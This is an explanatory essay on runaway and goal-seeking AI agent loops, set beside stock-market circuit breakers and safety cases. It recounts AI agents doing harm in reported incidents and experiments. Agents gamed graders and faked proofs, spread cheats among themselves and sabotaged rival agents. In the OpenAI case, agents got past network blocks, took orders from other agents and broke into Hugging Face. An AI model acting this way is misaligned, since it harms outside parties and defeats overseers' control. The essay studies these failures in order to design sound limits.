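Mandiant, Google's security company, describes the clearest case of a costly loop outside the laboratory in *AI risk and resilience* (2026). Churchill (2026) retells it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A financial company used an agent to find and correct anomalies in its accounts. The agent could read and change the company's billing databases.

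The agent came across a corrupted null value, an entry that should have marked missing data. The tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent tried to repair the entry, failed and tried again. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software, costing about $50,000, and disrupted live transactions. No attacker was involved. Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, blames the lack of a limit that would have halted the agent.

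The figures work out to more than four calls a second and about $3.30 a call. A model that waits for each result before its next call would rarely reach that speed, so the agent probably made many calls in parallel. Churchill writes that each attempt set off another burst of calls and describes the loop as recursive. If each failed attempt led to more than one new attempt, the loop was a true runaway, like two auto-responders that each send two replies to every message. But Churchill doesn't report whether the call rate changed over the hour. If it stayed level, the agent was closer to Knight's eighth server, which repeated the same mistake without speeding up.

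Either way, the loop had no effective stop condition, and the agent responded to each failure by trying again. The language model's general knowledge did not lead the agent to stop, even after thousands of failed repairs.

### Deletions in seconds

Two other incidents ended much sooner. In April 2026 an agent took nine seconds to delete a database at the company PocketOS, and in September another agent took 103 seconds to delete 48,000 files. Press accounts of the PocketOS case conflict, but the timings alone suggest that neither was a runaway.

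Nine seconds is enough for only a few calls to a model. The other deletion removed about 466 files a second, much faster than a language model can write a separate command for each file. Ordinary software must have done most of the deleting after one or a few commands. Both cases therefore look like single bad actions with very large effects. A limit on the number of calls could have saved the accounting company most of its money, but it would probably have made no difference to these deletions.

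A model can take a single bad action without self-conditioning, goal drift or feedback. The loop contributed by carrying out the model's output before anyone had read it.

A person could not have done much either once the deletions had begun. Someone who needed 30 seconds to notice and react would have been too late to save any of the PocketOS database. In the September case, about 14,000 files would have been gone by then, assuming they were deleted at an even rate.

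## What happens when many looped models share an environment

Two of the four predictions from the older failures remain to be tested: that copies of one model fail together, and that agents do harm faster than people can stop it. Both matter more when several agents use the same files, servers or message board, because each agent's actions become part of the others' input. Researchers have tested such groups in controlled experiments, and in July 2026 about 700 agents in an OpenAI test worked together to attack another company's systems.

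### Copies that make the same choice

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of Claude agents. In one, the agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. When they had no way to coordinate, they set up background programs that polled the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

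Ten such programs would need a little over two hours to send that many requests. The language models only had to start the programs, and ordinary software repeated the requests. Sending frequent requests is reasonable when one agent has the system to itself, but it fails when every agent does it. The retries that kept Amazon's servers busy during the AWS outage had a similar effect. This result supports the systems-safety view, and a limit on each agent's request rate would probably have prevented the flood.

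Anthropic blames such failures on how alike the copies are. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their working copy of the code. Agents that could write fiction about anything repeatedly chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". These results fit the prediction about identical copies but don't fully test it, because Anthropic used only its own models and didn't compare them with mixed groups. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since their contexts will differ.

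A group can also fail to use information that its members have. In another experiment, four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that favoured the right one. A single agent with all the group's facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups running other Claude models only 17 to 36% of the time, although no agent had instructions to mislead the others. Testing one fully informed agent would therefore have greatly overestimated how often most of these groups chose correctly.

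Sharing work also has benefits. A group of 45 agents with a common forum found 266 security faults in 15 software projects, while agents working separately found 21. The group used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of the faults it found were in code that the separate agents weren't told to search. In the code that both searched, they used a similar number of tokens per fault.

Agents found it harder to cooperate when their work overlapped. In groups of 80 building a game, two older Claude models proposed 876 and 980 code changes, but few reached the finished program because the changes conflicted. Some later models largely avoided conflicts by keeping each agent to its own files. This reduces the coupling between agents, much as dividing airspace into sectors does in air traffic control.

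### Three agents and one program

Anthropic also gave agents goals that could not all be met. Three copies of a model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran this 120 times per model, for up to four hours each.

With every model, the agents soon treated one another's work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs, and disguised their own code as somebody else's. One agent's defence looked like an attack to the other two, so the conflict escalated even though nobody had asked the agents to fight.

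With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. In many of the truces, the agents removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a speed contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their users' instructions. Both Mythos models that Anthropic tested sometimes locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce, so a run that ended in a truce wasn't necessarily harmless.

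A model would disguise a program only to achieve some further goal, so this experiment supports the view that a looped model pursues an outcome and treats whatever blocks it as an obstacle. The truces limit that view, because an agent that put its goal above everything else would not have accepted one. The conflict also depended on a fault outside the model, because the experimenters had given incompatible instructions.

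### A cheat in the shared record

Agents can also spread bad behaviour without any conflict. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and preregistered the design and predictions of each. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told the agent to write "ABORT" and explain if it couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass by breaking the rule.

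Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The rates below come from several of them, so they are only roughly comparable.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No work by other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
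| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Only 7% of these agents broke the rule, which is evidence against the idea that a loop is enough to make a model break a rule to raise its score. They could make up to 20 tool calls, and only the rule kept them from passing. When Vaid added a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Reynolds had argued that a loop steers toward an objective only if an evaluation returns to the input. Here, a description of the evaluation had a large effect before any result came back.

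Agents may copy a cheat in the record because they take it as permission or because it shows them a method. Vaid found evidence for both. Agents copied the same code far more often when the record marked it as accepted, which suggests permission. But many also copied cheats marked as rejected, which showed how to pass without signaling permission. A teammate's cheat had a stronger effect than an agent's own history, with all 84 agents copying a cheat presented as a teammate's work, compared with 72 of 84 when the same code appeared as their own earlier attempt.

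Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. The share grew by about 40% a round, as it would if each act of cheating led to more than one other. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and agents without one cheated 2% of the time.

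The planted cheater can't have caused all of this directly, because it had only six neighbours and about 21 of the 191 other agents (11%) cheated. Another of Vaid's experiments suggests that seeing honest teammates fail was a second cause. Only two of 314 agents with an empty record cheated, compared with 14% of those that had seen six honest teammates fail. The choice of problem also mattered a great deal. In the networks that worked on a different problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule, although a planted agent was cheating there too.

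Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after a second. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so this model's safety did carry over to a team on this kind of task. Vaid warns that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The experiments show how readily a cheat can spread. However, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so they can't establish how often cheats appear in ordinary use.

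### Twenty-seven minutes

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case study in which Google DeepMind researchers gave 100 Gemini agents 71 conjectures to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. One agent found, by itself, a flaw in the grader that let it cheat. Other agents learned the trick from a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used fake proofs to claim every problem that was still open.

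About a quarter of the agents objected by checking the fakes, complaining or refusing to continue, and tbreak adds that no person had tipped them off. But Vaid notes that they had no tools to stop the spread. Fourteen cheats among 100 agents were enough to use up the whole set of problems, so the others' honesty did little to protect the result. Carlucci and colleagues had questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, and in this case it would have been three minutes too long. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often this would happen again.

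Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily prevent such failures. Reid and colleagues describe a case from 2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. While four agents were organising an event, one running OpenAI's o3 invented a list that didn't exist. The others read about it in shared files and believed it was real. All four spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. An agent running Claude Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox.

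In the AI Village, people noticed the error in time and corrected it accurately, but the correction didn't last because the stored files kept reintroducing the wrong belief. Serval's model, by contrast, recovered from its wrong count when every new message began with the correct count.

### Tasks without a solution

The OpenAI incident of July 2026 combined several of these problems. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use a particular weakness to break into a practice program and bring back a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

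OpenAI has published a technical report on the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had records of about 1,300 agents' runs. By their count, roughly 1,200 agents used the shared message board and 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be highly persistent.

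The trouble began with the tasks, 198 of which (out of 898) no model had ever solved despite many attempts. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the intended weakness. An agent given one of those programs could never honestly meet the stop condition "task done". It could spend its whole budget, give up and fail, or cheat. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up, and some had budgets that lasted for days. Fortune (2026) reports that the models came to regard some tasks as impossible, and that this appears to have motivated the cheating.

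Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with the longest runs were also more likely to join the board.

Agents in ExploitGym could pass only by getting the flag, so an agent that truthfully reported that its task was impossible would have failed. A safe exit would have let agents report this without failing. Vaid's results suggest that this would have helped but not solved the problem, because the agents that cheated in those experiments had a safe exit.

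### A check that did not exist

Within hours of the first message on the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. Submitting it would have earned a pass, because OpenAI hadn't included a check on how they had obtained it. But the agents had read the paper about ExploitGym and expected the grader to check this.

For days afterwards, hundreds of agents looked for ways to deceive it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, and less to steal solutions. None of this could have earned a better score than the flag they already had. Like the engineers at Knight, the agents acted on an inaccurate process model.

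This mistake was hard to correct because the loop ended an agent's run when it submitted an answer, so feedback about its score arrived too late for it to use. Some agents tried to pass information about the grader to the others after their own runs had ended, even though this could ruin their chance of a pass. One with a large remaining budget agreed to finish early after others urged it to make the sacrifice. Contact with the group had changed what some agents worked towards, since this behaviour doesn't seem like that of an agent pursuing only its own score.

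### "Peers doing it"

On the morning of 11 July an agent reported a first success against Hugging Face. Until then, about 20% of the agents on the board had taken part in the attack. The share quickly rose above 90% among the 533 agents that had been active there for some time.

The news may have persuaded the other agents by showing them a method or by showing that others approved. Vaid could separate these two influences by changing a label, but nobody can do that with the incident. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

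METR used an AI model to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining at the busiest time. Agents could give several reasons. Of the 100, 97 said they wanted information about the grader or access to it, 25 said another agent had assigned them the work, and 21 mentioned helping the group. METR had no time to check the classification closely. Turpin and colleagues also showed that a model's written reasons can omit what influenced it.

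Orders from other agents clearly mattered in some cases. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work from it, directly or through other agents. OpenAI's staff had written the original task, but other agents were now writing part of each agent's prompt.

Very few agents resisted. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. No agent tried to alert a person, and METR found only three to six that considered it. Some of these reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, or that there was no user to tell. DeepMind's agents behaved very differently, but the two groups ran different models on very different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show why.

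### Warnings from May onwards

OpenAI had seen signs of the problem long before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents in training begin to exchange notes through a shared internal service |
| About 26 May | An internal team observes this and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents using a message board during an ExploitGym run, but the run continues |
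| 4–6 July | The agents' activity brings the shared service down, and OpenAI replaces it and blocks the weaknesses it has found |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were probably responsible |

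The repairs in early July removed the old board and some technical weaknesses but left the unsolvable tasks, the long budgets and the persistent model in place. Agents were exchanging messages again the day after testing resumed. They set up two boards about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second didn't know about the first. Nearly all the agents involved ran on the same model, so this supports the prediction that copies tend to go wrong in the same way.

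The prediction about speed fits less well. The agents went from their first commands on a Hugging Face machine to administrative control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, which is fast for an intrusion. But OpenAI's staff had two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the attack. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not realise how significant the message board was. The problem resembled the one at Buncefield, where news of the sticking gauge never fully reached the manager.

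OpenAI's monitoring did not end the attack either. Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

### Whether the agents treated limits as obstacles

In the July incident, many agents took part in an attack, even though their own reasoning often identified it as outside the task. They combined many steps that made sense only as parts of a plan. At least 96 of the runs METR examined contained faked results from the agent's own tools. These were small trials of a way to fool the grader, and METR found little sign that agents were trying to deceive people.

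The incident also comes close to the comparison proposed earlier between tasks where a limit blocks the goal and tasks where it doesn't. The rule to use only the intended weakness applied to every task, but it blocked the goal mainly on the unsolvable ones, and those dominated the message board. This is strong evidence, though not a clean test, because agents with hard tasks also ran for longer and so had more time to find the board. A proper experiment would give both groups equal time.

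The goal-seeking came partly from training, which OpenAI found had rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but found the original, copied it and received a reward. As training went on, agents tried more often to probe their surroundings for forbidden tools. They also learned to communicate through improvised channels, and training reinforced this. Kulveit and Hadshar had described a loop in which a model's outputs shape its successors through training text. Here, a similar loop operated through rewards and was much faster. The evidence therefore favours the version of the third view in which training makes models seek goals and the scaffold lets them act on those goals.

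The incident is weaker evidence about products on sale. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI stresses that the models were "operating under reduced safeguards". It had deliberately switched off some protections to measure the most the models could do. METR could not run the main research model itself, and it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack.

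In OpenAI's preliminary tests, putting a model in the company's production scaffold, with its usual instructions, made it more than 100 times less likely to break into outside systems during ExploitGym. This supports the systems-safety view and counts against assuming that one round of testing covers every scaffold, because the risk changed so much with the software and instructions around the model. A hundredfold reduction would have turned 700 attackers into about seven if the agents had acted independently, but a single agent's success was enough to bring in hundreds of others.

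## Whether limits and stops keep a loop safe

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while some of the company's usual protections were off, which suggests that loops may be safe enough if their owners keep the limits on. The three views of agent loops differ most on this point. On the first view, safety carries over from a prompt to a loop partly because a developer can halt the loop before mistakes accumulate. On the systems-safety view, a stop is another part that can interact badly with the rest. On the third view, an agent may treat the stop as an obstacle. Stock markets have the longest record of automatic stops on fast loops, and regulators have published much of it.

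### Halting a whole market

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%. US exchanges responded with market-wide circuit breakers, rules that halt all share trading once an index falls by a set amount. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives their history. The exchanges wrote it with advisers from large trading firms, so it is partly a self-assessment.

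The first stock market circuit breaker, in 1988, halted trading when the Dow fell 250 points, or 12%. The exchanges later raised the threshold to 350 points, but the index had risen so much that when the breaker first triggered, in October 1997, 350 points was only 4.5%. Trading resumed after half an hour, the index lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, and a second threshold closed the market for the day. The exchanges then changed the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%. In the Flash Crash of 2010, the Dow fell about 9%, which was too little to halt trading. Even a 10% fall wouldn't have halted it, because that rule applied only until 2:30 p.m. and the crash began just afterwards.

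Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 halts trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall halts it for another 15, and a 20% fall ends the day's trading. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

| Date | Halt began | Day's low | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12% |
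| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halts worked mechanically, and more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly. The Chicago exchange that trades E-minis had to halt its market by hand after a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and some 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime.

The index fell further after every halt, but a halt can't reverse a fall that has a real cause. The MWCB Working Group points instead to second-to-second price moves, which were smaller once trading had resumed. The study *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility rose immediately after reopening. It also found more buying of the shares that had fallen hardest, and concluded that the halts helped overall. But Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* quotes Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, who thinks the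 market "probably would have been fine without the trading halts". Nobody can know how March 2020 would have gone without them, so the record is better evidence that a whole market can stop safely than that the halts were necessary.

### Selling before the door closes

China introduced a similar circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day. Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. and the 7% threshold at 1:33. On 7 January it reached them at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., so the market was open for about 13 minutes that day.

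The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. According to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016), the regulator's spokesman denied that the breaker was the main cause of the slump but said that its negative effect "outweighed its positive effect". Shanghai's main index rose almost 2% the next day (Li, 2016), but one day's rise is weak evidence that the suspension helped.

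Many people suspected a magnet effect, in which the threshold for a trading halt draws prices towards it. Investors who expect a halt know they can't sell during it, so some sell early. Their selling brings the index closer to the threshold and leads others to sell too, so the prospect of a halt adds to the selling that the halt was meant to interrupt.

Jian and colleagues found that sudden price jumps became more likely near the threshold of China's circuit breaker, although the general trend and volatility of prices did not change. Demand for immediate trades rose, but the supply of waiting orders did not. In a comparison period without the breaker, they found no significant link between jumps and the distance to where the threshold would have been. The comparison matters because prices often behave wildly after a large fall, whether or not a halt is near. However, the breaker existed for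 only four trading days. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues also conclude that it failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news.

The American evidence is mixed. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which volatility rises sharply as a halt approaches, and reports a similar pattern in market data. The MWCB Working Group counters that the index fell by 6.07% on 11 March 2020 without reaching 7%, and by 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the March halts. Exchanges have some interest in defending rules they run, but their evidence counts against a strong magnet effect at 7%.

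The breaker's design probably explains much of the difference. China's thresholds were close together and low for a volatile market. They were also nearly the same as the 4.5% and 7.2% falls that halted the American market in 1997, after which SEC staff concluded that the American thresholds were too low.

### A morning with 1,278 pauses

A market-wide breaker doesn't stop a single share from collapsing, as Accenture's did in the Flash Crash, so US exchanges added price bands under the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan. For most shares in large companies, the band extends 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes. If that average is $25, the share can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. When the best available price reaches the edge of the band, traders have 15 seconds to clear the orders there. If they don't, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes.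 Because the band moves with the average, it slows a steady fall but doesn't prevent it.

Usually no pause is necessary. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) cites analyses in which more than 90% of these episodes at the edge of the band ended in under five seconds.

The bands did much worse on 24 August 2015, after a sell-off in Asia. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) gives the SEC's count of 1,278 trading pauses. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold many companies' shares but trade like a single share. That is an average of more than three pauses per product, and the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) mentions one fund that had 11.

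A fund's price should follow the prices of the shares it holds, but many of those shares had not yet started trading that morning, so traders had little basis for pricing a fund sensibly when it reopened. The ICI, which represents investment funds, adds that the exchanges had no common procedure for reopening. They have since agreed that nobody may resume trading in a share until its main exchange has held an auction, and that the auction continues over a gradually wider price range if it doesn't produce a price. According to the exchanges, this worked well in the volatile market of February 2018, though no day like 24 August had tested it by 2019.

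The market-wide breaker didn't trigger that morning, though perhaps it should have. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the SEC's summary, explains that the S&P 500 index used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened on their main exchange. The largest fund tracking the index fell 7.8%, while the index showed a fall of only 5.2%. As at Buncefield, an automatic stop depended on a reading that was no longer accurate.

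The bands must be narrow enough to prevent trades at absurd prices, but wide enough that pauses don't stop prices from adjusting to news. They used to be twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day, and when they narrowed at 9:45, trading in some shares paused although nothing unusual had happened to them. The exchanges asked to abolish the wider bands, although past data suggested that this could quadruple the number of pauses and near-pauses in shares at the open. They expected traders to adapt, and the SEC agreed.

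### Checking orders before they leave

Circuit breakers and price bands act once orders have reached the market. A rule the SEC adopted in 2010 also requires brokers to check orders beforehand. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker's system must reject orders that would exceed a preset limit on credit or capital, that have an implausible price or size, or that look like duplicates. The checks must be automatic if any electronic system helps to carry out the trade.

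The broker must also have direct and exclusive control of the checks. It may buy the software from another company, but not from the customer whose orders it checks. Only the broker can adjust a customer's limit during the day.

Knight Capital was subject to this rule when it failed in 2012, but it hadn't connected its $2 million account limit to anything that could block an order. Firms still have such gaps. *Market Access Rule*, from the brokers' self-regulatory body FINRA, lists firms that exempted certain types of order from their checks or set unreasonable limits. The checks' failures are much easier to find than their successes because nobody counts the faulty orders they have blocked.

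### The same limits on agents

A scaffold can apply similar limits to a language-model agent. Each has a typical blind spot.

| Limit | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on steps or spending | Endless retries | One command that deletes a database |
| Permission before irreversible actions | Known types of deletion, payment or message | Harmful actions that nobody put on the list |
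| Restricted access | Actions that need a blocked tool or network | Misuse of the tools that remain |
| Monitoring | Suspicious patterns over many steps | Damage done before anyone responds |
| An allowed way to give up | Pointless work on an impossible task | An agent that wrongly reports success |
| Human approval | Actions that a careful reader would refuse | Actions that the person approves unread |

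Permission checks in the scaffold are the closest counterpart of the brokers' rule, because they apply before the action and the model doesn't control them. A condition such as "or stop after 20 turns" is more like letting a customer supply the broker's checks, because the agent helps to judge whether the condition is met by reporting its own progress.

Caps can go out of date, as the exchanges' thresholds in points did. If model calls become ten times cheaper, a $50 spending cap allows ten times as many actions. An owner who cares about the number of actions should therefore cap that as well as spending.

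An agent most clearly needs a way to give up when its task can't be done. In May 2026, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, unintentionally making it impossible because the agent had no internet access. The agent worked on it for a long time and eventually tried to break into an internal service to get online. Permission to report that the files were unavailable would have given it a legitimate way to finish, as long as the training didn't score such a report as a failure. Vaid's experiments showed, however, that some agents cheat even when they are allowed to give up.

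Human approval is a weaker safeguard when requests are frequent and almost always safe. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. The person reviewing them sees a harmful request about once every five days, after roughly a thousand that deserved approval. That person is unlikely to still read each one closely, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people in this position to start approving requests without checking them. The approval rate doesn't show whether this has happened, because careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything. A company could find out by occasionally inserting a test request that staff should refuse but that would do no harm if approved.

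Asking the user less often should also help. In the "auto-review" mode of OpenAI's Codex, a second model examines actions that need special permission, and either blocks a risky one or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the July incident. Flagging most of them is useful, but it isn't enough if a single action can do lasting damage.

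### How much harm comes before the stop

A rough estimate helps in choosing among these limits:

harm ≈ actions per second × harm per action × seconds until the loop stops

The agent that deleted 48,000 files removed about 466 a second. Stopping it after 30 seconds would have saved 71% of them, and stopping it after ten seconds would have saved 90%. To lose no more than 100 files, someone would have had to stop it within about a fifth of a second, which is impossible. A scaffold that requires permission to delete more than 100 files can limit the loss to 100 files no matter how slowly people react.

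The agent that spent $50,000 trying to repair an entry in a company's accounts spent about $3.33 per call. A cap of 200 calls would have reduced the bill to about $670. The agent made more than four calls a second, so it would have reached the cap within 48 seconds. If a person had intervened after ten minutes, the agent would already have spent $8,300.

Both results are approximate. Calls already under way when the agent reaches a cap can still add to the cost, and the price of a call doesn't include the harm to customers whose transactions the agent disrupted. The first hundred files might also include the only copy of something important. A cap can also be too low. If an ordinary repair sometimes takes 300 calls, a cap of 200 will interrupt it, and the owner may then raise or remove the cap.

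The estimate assumes a steady rate, but delay does far more harm in a runaway loop. If a loop starts at one action a second and doubles its rate every minute, it takes about 2,700 actions in five minutes and 89,000 in ten. Responding in ten minutes instead of five therefore multiplies the harm by 33, rather than doubling it as in a steady loop.

### OpenAI's changes after July 2026

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident shows that deciding whether to stop a run can take up much of the response time. After the alert of 27 June, on-call staff investigated and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 19 July, another alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and staff began to stop the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a machine in OpenAI's own network and created an administrator account.

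The new procedure puts more pressure on staff to stop. Automated monitors examine the models' written reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI was still building two more tools when it published the report. One would let staff halt every run of a given type at once, and the other would end a run automatically if nobody responded to the alert.

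According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this judgement about an incident it had already studied, and a different incident might look less suspicious. If both half-hours ran out, the pause would come an hour after the warning sign. That would have been soon enough to cut short an intrusion that lasted almost two days, but too late to stop DeepMind's mathematics agents, whose fake proofs covered every open problem within 27 minutes.

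OpenAI has also made changes that depend less on anyone's reaction. It now limits outgoing connections to approved destinations and runs risky code in isolated virtual machines. Two separate layers of controls restrict that code's network access, and OpenAI has added protections to keep the code from changing those restrictions. OpenAI designed these measures assuming that any one layer might fail.

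### Where better stops fall short

With limits this strict, fast, independent stops can contain some loops, whether those loops pursue goals or merely repeat a mistake. But this depends a good deal on the loop and its surroundings.

A stop needs to depend on a measurement that changes when harm occurs. Chen criticises circuit breakers that depend on price alone, since a large fall may be a reasonable response to bad news, and recommends looking for direct signs that trading has become disorderly. A scaffold can easily count deleted files and money spent, but it would find it much harder to measure whether an agent's advice to customers is slightly wrong. An agent could give such advice for months without exceeding any limit.

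A loop also needs a safe state to stop in. A paused market is fairly safe because people still own their shares, although they can't sell them. Stop orders offer less protection. One financial adviser had set them to sell his clients' funds after a 15% fall, but on 24 August 2015 the funds sold at losses of about 30%. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave two incomplete copies. Database software can prevent this by grouping changes so that either all take effect or none do, but no software can do the same for emails already sent. If an agent is running a plant's cooling system, something else has to take over the cooling before the agent can safely stop.

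Restarting too early is also a problem. The funds that paused repeatedly in August 2015 reopened before traders could price them properly. OpenAI resumed its tests in July without removing the unsolvable tasks.

Finally, a stop works only if the system doesn't get around it. Traders who sell before a trading halt break no rule, but they can still defeat the halt's purpose. An agent that can see its remaining budget might do something similar, such as skipping the last tests to finish before it runs out. Researchers could check this by comparing runs where the agent can see the budget with runs where it can't.

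The July agents went much further in getting around limits. On the night of 9 July, one of them tried to reach the internet from a machine it had taken over, and OpenAI's network controls refused the connection. The agent then reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. This supports the view that agents can treat limits as obstacles to get around, because a runaway loop would probably have repeated the refused request until its budget ran out.

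Better stops could therefore be enough to keep an agent like the accounting one safe, since its calls were easy to count and it could have left the faulty entry for a person to repair. They are not enough for a persistent agent that has many tools and the skill to find flaws in its limits. The agent on 9 July used a previously unknown weakness, so checking the block against a list of known weaknesses would not have shown that it was unsafe. Owners of such agents need to test their limits against the most capable model they plan to run, and test them again whenever they replace that model.

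## What a safety case for a looped model has to show

A limit that holds in such tests is one piece of evidence that an agent is safe. A safety case combines many such pieces by breaking its overall claim into smaller claims and giving evidence for each.

Suppose a company wants to show that the auth.ts agent won't destroy customers' data. It might argue that the agent has no password for the customer database, that no file the agent can read contains one, and that staff can restore the database from a backup within an hour. The evidence would be a list of the agent's permissions, a search of those files and the record of a practice restoration. This argument holds even if the model behaves badly, but only while the setting stays the same. If a programmer later saves the password in the agent's folder, the case fails, even though the model and the scaffold haven't changed.

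The description of the setting can also be wrong from the start. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth dated from January 2026 but was found only in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A safety case that assumed those tests were offline would have been invalid for months without anyone knowing.

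### Unable, contained or trusted

Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments for advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). Three are now common:

- The model is unable to do the harm, even if it tries.
- The model might be able to do the harm, but the measures around it would prevent this.
- The model could do the harm, but it can be trusted not to.

They also described a fourth, for a time when developers can rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have already proved credible.

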